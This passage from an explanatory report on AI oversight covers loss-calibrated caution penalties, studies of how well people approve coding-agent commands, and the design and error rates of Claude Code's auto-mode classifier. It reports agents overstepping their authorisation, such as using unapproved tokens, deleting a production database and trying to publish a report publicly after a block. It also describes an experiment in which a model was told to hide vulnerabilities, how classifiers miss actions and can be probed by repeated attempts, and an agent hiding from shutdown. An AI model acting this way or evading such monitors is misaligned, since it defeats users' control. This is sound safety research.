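| None | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| None | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Rough | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
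| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |

The agent with no prior knowledge did worse under the stricter limit, ending 28% of its episodes in a dangerous square, compared with 11% under the looser limit. Every action near a danger seemed to exceed the 1% risk limit, so the agent went into safety mode. It had no information about which action was safest, so it picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, it rated that action the safest and repeated it on every later visit. In one run, it stood on the same square until it slipped off.

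The agent with accurate knowledge failed more often than the one with rough knowledge. It correctly estimated a 1% chance of slipping from a neighbouring square into a dangerous one, which was just within the fixed limit, so it walked right beside the dangerous squares. The other agent estimated the same chance at 6.25% and stayed further away. The behaviour that a fixed limit allows therefore depends on the agent's beliefs, and designers may not know how accurate those are. One way to address this is to adjust the agent's caution according to what happens.

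### Comparing each action with doing nothing

The method that does this, Calibrated Collective Oversight, grew out of an earlier way to discourage large side effects. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designers choose N extra goals, and the penalty for action a in state s is

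|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, a₀)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, a₀)|.

Here a₀ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ (lambda) times the penalty, after scaling the penalty to the size of the Q values. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

A warehouse robot, for example, might be able to score 10 on one extra goal and 8 on another if it does nothing now. If it pushes a crate into a corner for good, those scores become 10 and 2, a total change of 6, which is the penalty. If it goes round the crate, they become 9 and 8, and the penalty is 1. Irreversible changes tend to get high penalties because they rule out so much, but the penalty is also larger for a ruined warehouse than for a footprint in the grass. The extra goals don't have to be sensible. In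 the tests described in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), randomly drawn goals were enough to avoid side effects that nobody had listed.

The formula calculates the penalty by comparing an action with doing nothing at that moment. If it used the starting state instead, the agent would be penalized for changes it did not cause, such as the moving hands of a clock. A comparison with the world as it would be had the agent never acted would make less sense the longer the agent worked.

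The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off to correct it. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal. If it hides, it keeps its abilities. That is a gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would allow the agent to hide.

### Letting losses set the level of caution

The designers still have to choose λ, and the method gives them no way to predict how often a given λ will lead to harm. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust λ while the agent works. They also replace the Q values, which are hard to calculate for a language model, with scores from several reviewers they call overseers. Overseers can be smaller models, simple rules or anything else that produces a number.

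In state s, the agent has a set of candidate actions that always includes a fallback action, a₀. U(s, a) is the agent's own rating of action a, and qᵢ(s, a) is the score from overseer i. The total disagreement with the fallback is

Δ(s, a) = |q₁(s, a) − q₁(s, a₀)| + … + |q_N(s, a) − q_N(s, a₀)|,

and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a).

If there is a tie with the fallback, it takes the fallback. After each step, the system observes a loss, ℓ, between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates λ:

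new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α (alpha) is the average loss the designers are willing to accept and η (eta) sets how strongly λ reacts. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a full loss raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and a safe step lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. It takes 19 safe steps to cancel one loss, so λ stays level when one step in 20, or 5%, is a loss.

Here is a made-up case with three possible actions:

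| Action | U | Δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Fallback | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the bold action while λ is below 0.5, the moderate one while λ is between 0.5 and 4, and the fallback when λ is 4 or more. If λ starts at 0, the agent takes the bold action six times in a row and incurs a loss each time. These losses raise λ to 0.57, so the agent switches to the moderate action. Every safe step then lowers λ, and after 15 of them the agent tries the bold action again. From then on, it takes the bold action once every 20 steps, because the system only adjusts λ and never records that the bold action caused the losses.

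Overman and Bayati proved that after n steps,

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is the level at which the agent always takes the fallback. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. In the made-up case, λ₀ = 0 and λ̄ = 4, so the extra term is 41/n. After 10,000 steps, the average loss can be at most about 5.4%. After 100 steps, the bound is 46%, which is hardly a guarantee.

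### Results on code and text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches at different levels of effort, and the lowest-effort patch served as the fallback. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told the model to hide a security vulnerability in the highest-effort patch. The agent's rating, U, rose with effort, so the agent always preferred the highest-effort patch. Ten overseers, each a call to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every patch after seeing four random files from the project. Choosing a patch with a hidden vulnerability counted as a loss, and η was 0.3.

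The last column of the table shows the calculated result of ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the patches with the most and the least effort, in the proportion that gives the same vulnerability rate. This column is not from the paper.

| Target (α) | Patches with a vulnerability | Problems solved | Solved with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% | – |
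| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The vulnerability rate stayed close to or below the target, but the agent solved only about one to four more problems out of 300 than random choice would have. The system can meet its target even with poor overseers, because λ rises until the agent falls back often enough. These results therefore show that the rule for updating λ works, but not that the overseers could recognise the vulnerabilities. The medium-effort patches never contained a vulnerability, so always choosing them would also have been safe, but the main comparison doesn't include this option.

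In a simpler version of the test, 30% of the preferred patches had vulnerabilities. At a target of 5%, the system blocked 78.7% of the vulnerable patches, but it took the fallback on 66.5% of all problems. Falling back at random that often would have blocked about two thirds of the vulnerable patches. At a target of 20%, the system blocked 32.8% of the vulnerable patches.

The method's clearest advantage is that it adapts. In another test, the share of preferred patches with a vulnerability jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. At a target of 5%, the agent chose a vulnerable patch for 6.1% of the problems during the dangerous period. The figure was 18.2% with a majority vote of the overseers, using a threshold that the researchers kept refitting to all past results.

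Overman and Bayati also used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers scored each option for concerns such as harm or honesty. The games have no option to do nothing, so the fallback was the option with the fewest ethical violations, and a loss meant committing more violations than necessary. With η = 0.1 and ten runs of 100 steps per setting, the average results were:

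| Target (α) | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In the first game, the agent could avoid many violations without losing reward. In the second, even the loosest target reduced its reward by about a fifth. But the overseers were hardly needed in either game. To find the fallback, the system used another call to Sonnet 4.5 to count the violations in every option before the agent chose. It could have used those counts to reject every option with more violations than necessary.

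Another test compared the method with attainable utility preservation at a fixed λ, using an agent that crossed a grid where animals were common in summer and rare in winter. When the two agents were matched to do harm equally often (on about 22.5% of steps), the one with an adjustable λ earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the other. On sample walks through the same summer and winter scenes, the adjustable agent harmed fewer animals in summer (61 compared with 88) but more in winter (55 compared with 19), so its total was slightly higher. The system can control only what the loss measures, which here was whether a step harmed any animals, not how many.

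### What an average rate permits

A limit on the average loss differs from a limit on the total chance of catastrophe, which is the goal of the theory of mentors. A 5% target permits 500 losses in 10,000 steps. That may be acceptable for clumsy emails but not for deleted databases. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and say it should complement checks on individual actions.

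A lower target does not solve this, because λ rises only after a loss. In the made-up case, the agent caused six losses before changing its behaviour, and the paper constructs a similar case to show that such a run of early losses can be unavoidable. Starting with a high λ only delays the first loss. If λ starts at 4, the agent takes the fallback once, then takes the moderate action for about 700 steps while λ slowly falls, and then tries the bold action. With a target of zero, λ would never fall, so a high enough start would prevent any loss. But then λ would never change, and the agent would always take the fallback, or whatever else its initial level of caution allowed.

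The system also needs a report of each loss. If reports arrive up to D steps late, the bound grows by D/n. For example, if vulnerabilities are found up to 1,000 patches later, the bound over 10,000 patches rises by ten percentage points. Random errors in the reported losses largely cancel out over time, but systematic ones do not. If nobody ever discovers a certain kind of vulnerability, the system counts each patch that contains it as a safe step and lowers λ.

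The overseers must also score every harmful action at least slightly differently from the fallback. If a patch's hidden vulnerability makes no difference to any score, Δ is zero and no value of λ will stop the agent from choosing that patch. If the difference is tiny, λ must be so large that it also blocks most useful actions. Δ also ignores the direction of a difference, so a patch that the overseers consider safer than the fallback gets the same penalty as one they consider more dangerous by the same amount. Penalizing gains made sense when they might mean that an agent was avoiding being switched off, but it makes less sense for safety scores.

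Finally, the proof assumes that the fallback never causes a loss. The researchers tried four ways of choosing it on the software problems, and the vulnerability rate stayed within 1.1 percentage points of a 10% target each time. But two of the three patches were always free of vulnerabilities, so a safe fallback was easy to find. If the fallback instead does harm on 10% of steps and the target is 5%, the method can get stuck. Once λ is high enough for the agent to take only the fallback, the losses keep pushing λ up, and the agent keeps doing harm on 10% of steps even if a safer action is available. If a quadcopter near the ground falls back on cutting its rotors, more caution makes a crash more likely.

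## How well people review a coding agent's commands

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the user by default before it ran a command. Asking is worthwhile only if people catch enough of the dangerous commands. The earlier worked example assumed that they catch nine in ten, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which they caught fewer than one in seven.

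### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study instead of on their own projects. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic reviewer that approves or blocks actions for the user.

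The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person would have added very little as a second check on auto mode, because people caught only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If either could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

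People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to what they approve after answering many prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different testers. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. They also had a fairly good reason to expect the next prompt to be harmless, because the previous 50 had been.

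Catch rates alone don't show which reviewer is better, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not say how many harmless prompts the testers refused, and it measured auto mode's false alarms in separate tests.

### Whether people do better with something to lose

The 13.6% may be too low for someone guarding their own production database, because the testers had nothing at stake. Approving a destructive command in a disposable environment does no real harm, and people seem to know this. Of the 107 software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82.2% said they were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

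Higher stakes don't reliably make people careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the others for six of seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to say they often approved at least one type of action without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more prompts without close review. These are self-reports, so they don't measure how many dangerous commands developers let through.

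Anthropic's closest evidence on how well people review commands comes from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for was more than twice as common under manual approval as under auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic also sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Anthropic gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Independent studies have found much higher catch rates, but under rather different conditions.

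In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant as it handled a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or announcing the trip publicly. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) collected 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much information the prompt showed.

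| Study | Unsafe requests | Unsafe requests that people blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% | About 66% |

In the last three studies, danger was so common that people had good reason to look for it, and Wauters's players knew the game was testing them. Those players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the machine, while Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous. Most people can probably recognise such a command when they are looking for one, so Anthropic's testers seem to have missed them mainly because they weren't paying attention. Anthropic's study was more realistic in one respect, because danger in ordinary work is rare and comes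 without warning, but its testers had nothing at risk. None of these studies measured people protecting their own files.

The programmer Simon Willison, who has often warned about the security of coding agents, agreed with the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make an agent safe. But Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also called for independent confirmation of a different claim, about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

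In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The dispute is therefore about how many users review actions carefully and how long they keep doing so.

### What a high approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. The figure is weak evidence for that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous, and Anthropic itself says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Trębacz and colleagues cite an example from OpenAI in which an automatic reviewer, which can't get tired, approved 713 of 720 actions, or 99%. A person who reads every prompt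 can have nearly the same approval rate as one who reads none. The experiment could distinguish between them because it included a command that a careful reader would have refused.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 47.7% said they read an agent's requests for approval carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others. Careful code review is a poor substitute for reviewing commands, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

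### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so the same people are evidently willing to say no to a different kind of request.

People often reject a plan to ask for a better one, and a harmless plan can still not be what the user wanted, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the most common reason developers gave for stepping in while an agent worked was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). 51% had intervened because it changed more than they had asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

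Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval prompts in existing products and finds that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, while the most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the least. For instance, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the script contains.

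A request can be easy to read and still leave out what the user needs to judge it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the user can't see the problem without knowing what the file contains.

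The contrast suggests asking people what they want and what they have authorised, which they know better than any reviewer. A user can say whether an old database is still needed, or whether a website may go offline for ten minutes. Having the same person look for one dangerous line among dozens of routine ones is a poor use of their attention. Many developers seem to want to be asked about their wishes and permissions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when their instructions were ambiguous.

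However, people still need to check an agent's actions after approving its plan, especially when the agent explores. A plan describes what the agent expects to do, and the agent starts exploring when something unexpected happens. A plan for the PocketOS agent's routine task would probably not have mentioned deleting the production database. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that someone has to assess an agent's actions while it runs, because tests beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions and reviewing the output afterwards misses errors.

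Users who put in more effort do not always judge an agent's work better. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

### How users get out of the prompts

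Reviewers can catch only the bad actions they see, and many users arrange for most actions to skip review. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

Users usually avoid approval prompts by writing an allow-rule, which tells the agent to stop asking about a certain kind of command. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A rule that allows one code formatter does little harm, but 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as broad as allowing every command, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the network.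 If these are shares of all active users, as their sum of 48% suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule exempted almost every command from review.

Users can also turn the checks off. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions and people catch 13.6% of those they see, the bypassed sessions alone reduce the share caught to about 10%, before counting commands that allow-rules approve automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier finding by Anthropic that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that people allow more autonomy as they gain experience.

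OpenAI has seen the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". Others switched to Full Access, a mode in which the sandbox blocks nothing. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI sells an automatic reviewer, so it too has an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

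Researchers with no such product report similar behaviour on a smaller scale. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts gave the user too little information. Such reports can't show how often unattended agents do harm, because they leave out sessions that went well.

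*Options, Not Clicks* suggests making the "Always Allow" shortcut safer instead of removing it. In its system, each "Always Allow" covers only actions within a specific boundary, while the ordinary version used for comparison gave unrestricted use of a whole tool. Participants used the safer version more, and it reduced unnecessary prompts.

### What asking is worth at these catch rates

In the earlier example of the rule qpL > c, the risky command had an expected repair time (pL) of 10 minutes, and asking took one minute (c). With a catch rate (q) of 0.136, asking prevents 1.36 minutes of repair on average, slightly more than the minute it takes. After 50 prompts, the catch rate is 0.05, and asking prevents only 0.5 minutes, less than it takes. The automatic reviewer, with a catch rate of 0.89, would prevent 8.9 minutes.

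These catch rates also affect which commands are worth asking a reviewer about. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful commands, asking about a command that could cause 10,000 minutes of repair is worthwhile only if the chance of that harm is above roughly one in 9,000. The chance has to be above about one in 1,360 if the reviewer catches 13.6%, and above one in 500 if the reviewer catches 5%.

One minute may be too high an estimate for a click, however, especially from someone who isn't reading. The people in Yan's study who had to approve every action took about eight seconds, or 0.13 minutes, over each. If a review takes that long, even the late-session question is worth asking, since it saves 0.5 minutes. But asking also interrupts the user's other work and leaves the agent idle, which can last hours if the user has gone home.

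Asking a person to review more commands can make the agent less safe, because the extra questions wear out the attention that the risky commands need. Take the earlier case of a thousand commands, ten of them with 10 minutes of expected repair each and the other 990 with a thousandth of that. If the agent asks only about the ten, while the person still catches 17%, ten minutes of review prevents 17 minutes of repair. If it asks about all thousand and the catch rate falls to 5%, a thousand minutes of review prevents about 5.5. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument about attention in general, and also shows why picking out the risky commands is hard. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

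Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make people careful. In Yan's study, people who reviewed all 18 actions approved 40.3% of the seven overreaching ones. A second group saw only ten prompts, because a model let the other actions through, and approved 46.1% of the same seven. A third group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, saw about 11 prompts each, and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up, and the third group's prompts depended on the rules they had chosen. Still, choosing "ask me" was less cautious than it looked. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every overreaching action of that kind without stopping anything the task required, but only 10 of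 35 people chose it.

Better prompts look more promising. With an ordinary prompt, Hossain and colleagues' participants blocked 45% of unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds. When the prompt also gave the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, they blocked 67.5%. With a version that used the same facts to explain what the action would lead to, they blocked 75.8%, though the gain over 67.5% could be due to chance. Participants took 33 seconds with this version and approved slightly fewer harmless requests (85.8%, compared with 91.7% for the ordinary prompt). For the command with 10 minutes of expected repair, the extra 17 seconds of review would save about three more minutes of repair. The catch rates for the ordinary prompt and this version would probably both be lower in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of all requests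 are unsafe.

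## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier that approves or blocks actions

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. It uses a language model to do the same job as the Blocker in the Atari experiments, but the model follows written rules instead of imitating a person's past decisions. Written rules can cover commands that nobody has labelled. It is harder to work out, from a few lines of conversation, what the user has authorised.

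### The path of one action

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project. It can exist on the user's computer, on a server that colleagues share, or both. In an incident Anthropic adapted from its internal log, the agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by matching a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them.

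In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, an action takes one of three paths:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, run without review.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Checking them would slow down ordinary coding, and the user can inspect them later with version control, the software that records each change to the code.
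3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project folder.

The command to delete branches therefore goes to the classifier, which works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it doesn't, the model receives the same material again in the second stage, with instructions to reason before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need the slower reasoning.

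The classifier's instructions tell it to judge what an action would do, not how the command looks. If the agent writes and then runs a script, the classifier should judge the script's contents. At launch, the classifier had more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, switching off logging or changing shared systems. Users can add rules and list the servers and services they trust.

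Rules the user has already written for particular commands apply before the classifier does. Auto mode keeps narrow rules, such as one that allows a single test command, but suspends rules that would allow almost any code to run, including the broad Python rules that many users had written to avoid permission prompts.

By November 2026, the first two paths had exceptions. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, Claude Code asks the user the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project folder. Edits to certain sensitive files inside the project, such as version control records, now go to the classifier.

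### When a helpful action exceeds what the user authorised

Deleting old branches on the server would have helped with the clean-up, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The request was vague and the deletion was irreversible, so auto mode should block it. The agent that searched for other access tokens after a login error made a similar mistake, because nobody had given it permission to use them.

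Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. It is hard to detect because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. An exploring agent is especially prone to it because the user's request rarely covers the alternatives the agent tries. The classifier's instructions therefore distinguish actions the user authorised from those that merely serve the user's goal. The classifier should treat an action as unauthorised if the agent chose it on its own.

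Under the current rules, some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, stay blocked whatever the user writes. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a user can authorise most other dangerous actions only by describing the exact action. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history. Asking it to "clean up the repo" does not, and a general remark that the agent may force-push is not enough because it doesn't name the branch.

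The credential search also shows a limit of reviewing only some actions. Anthropic writes that this search would have reached the classifier, presumably because the agent ran it as a shell command. If an agent instead finds a token with the built-in tool for reading project files, the classifier can't intervene until the agent tries to use the token. That may still be early enough. At PocketOS, for example, the damage happened only when the agent used the token to delete a database.

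### Why the classifier does not read the agent's explanations

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (commands and other requests). Claude Code removes everything else the agent writes so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. For example, an agent trying to delete a branch might claim, perhaps by mistake, that the user had already agreed or that the branch was its own.

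Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls, such as the contents of files and web pages, from the classifier's input. Attackers can plant instructions in these results to take control of the agent, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a file might contain an instruction to post the project's passwords to a website. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still block the post because the user didn't ask for it.

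Anthropic tested other combinations on examples of overeager behaviour. The classifier did worse when it also read the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it read only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

Removing tool results can hide information the classifier needs. In another incident, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to cancel the job with the most similar name. The command contains only a job number, so without the search results the classifier can't determine whose job it is, or even whether the agent made the number up.

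Anthropic has since reduced this problem by having Claude Code supply some facts itself. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and reports the result to the classifier. It also reports whether an upload's destination is public or private. Because these facts come from the software rather than the agent's account, the agent can't misrepresent them.

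An agent can also delegate part of its task to a second agent, which can obscure what the user wanted. The first agent's instructions look like a user's request to the second agent, so everything in them seems authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instructions before the second agent starts, while it can still compare them with what the user wrote. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end, in case something the second agent read has taken control of it.

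A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test these defences with 72 attacks, each tried ten times. No attempt succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

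### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal instead of a result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

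This avoids much of the waiting, because the agent can usually carry on with something else. For a few very destructive commands, such as deleting the user's home folder, Claude Code skips the classifier by default and asks the user directly. In a terminal, if nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command and the agent continues without it.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The limit is meant to stop an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want, but a dangerous action can still get through before the agent reaches it. Suppose an agent tries three ways of doing the same dangerous thing, and each has an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Real attempts would resemble each other, so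 the true figure is probably lower, but an agent that explores after every refusal is in effect searching for the classifier's mistakes, as the Road Runner agent did.

In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run when the agent reached the limit. By November, it blocked the action but let the agent keep working, so the limit no longer stops a persistent agent in an unattended run.

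Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block every attempt to upload code until the user lifts the restriction. The agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. However, the classifier rereads the restriction from the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long session and drops the message that contained it. A formal rule in the settings can't be lost this way.

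### Error rates at launch

In March, Anthropic published error rates from three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out. It used the first set to measure false positives.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
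| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions the first stage flagged, so it reduces false positives but adds false negatives. It released about 95% of the harmless actions it reviewed and about 11% of the real overeager ones.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases. The classifier missed about nine of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases may also be easier than average. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overstepping that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, so it may do better on them than it would on new ones.

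To see what these rates mean in practice, assume that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous:

| | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | about 9 | about 1 | about 849 |
| Both stages | about 8 | about 2 | about 40 |

With both stages, the classifier blocks about 48 actions, only one in six of which is dangerous. Frequent blocks are therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is preventing harm. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and takes this as a sign that auto mode is working. But if the classifier reviewed an average of 26 harmless actions per session, false positives alone would produce a block in about 10% of sessions.

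The second stage is worth having if the errors it prevents do more harm than the errors it adds. In the example, it prevents about 809 false blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. If that action took 10,000 minutes to repair, as in the earlier calculations, the second stage would save time only if each false block wasted more than about 13 minutes. Anthropic expects most false blocks to require only a single retry, which is usually much quicker. But without the second stage, the classifier would reach the limit of twenty blocks about every 230 actions, and the user would be called back each time. This would bring back the approval fatigue that auto mode is meant to avoid.

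### Mistaking a related request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push, but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, the agent tried a force-push after the user asked it to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project). The request was related to the force-push but didn't mention it. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one.

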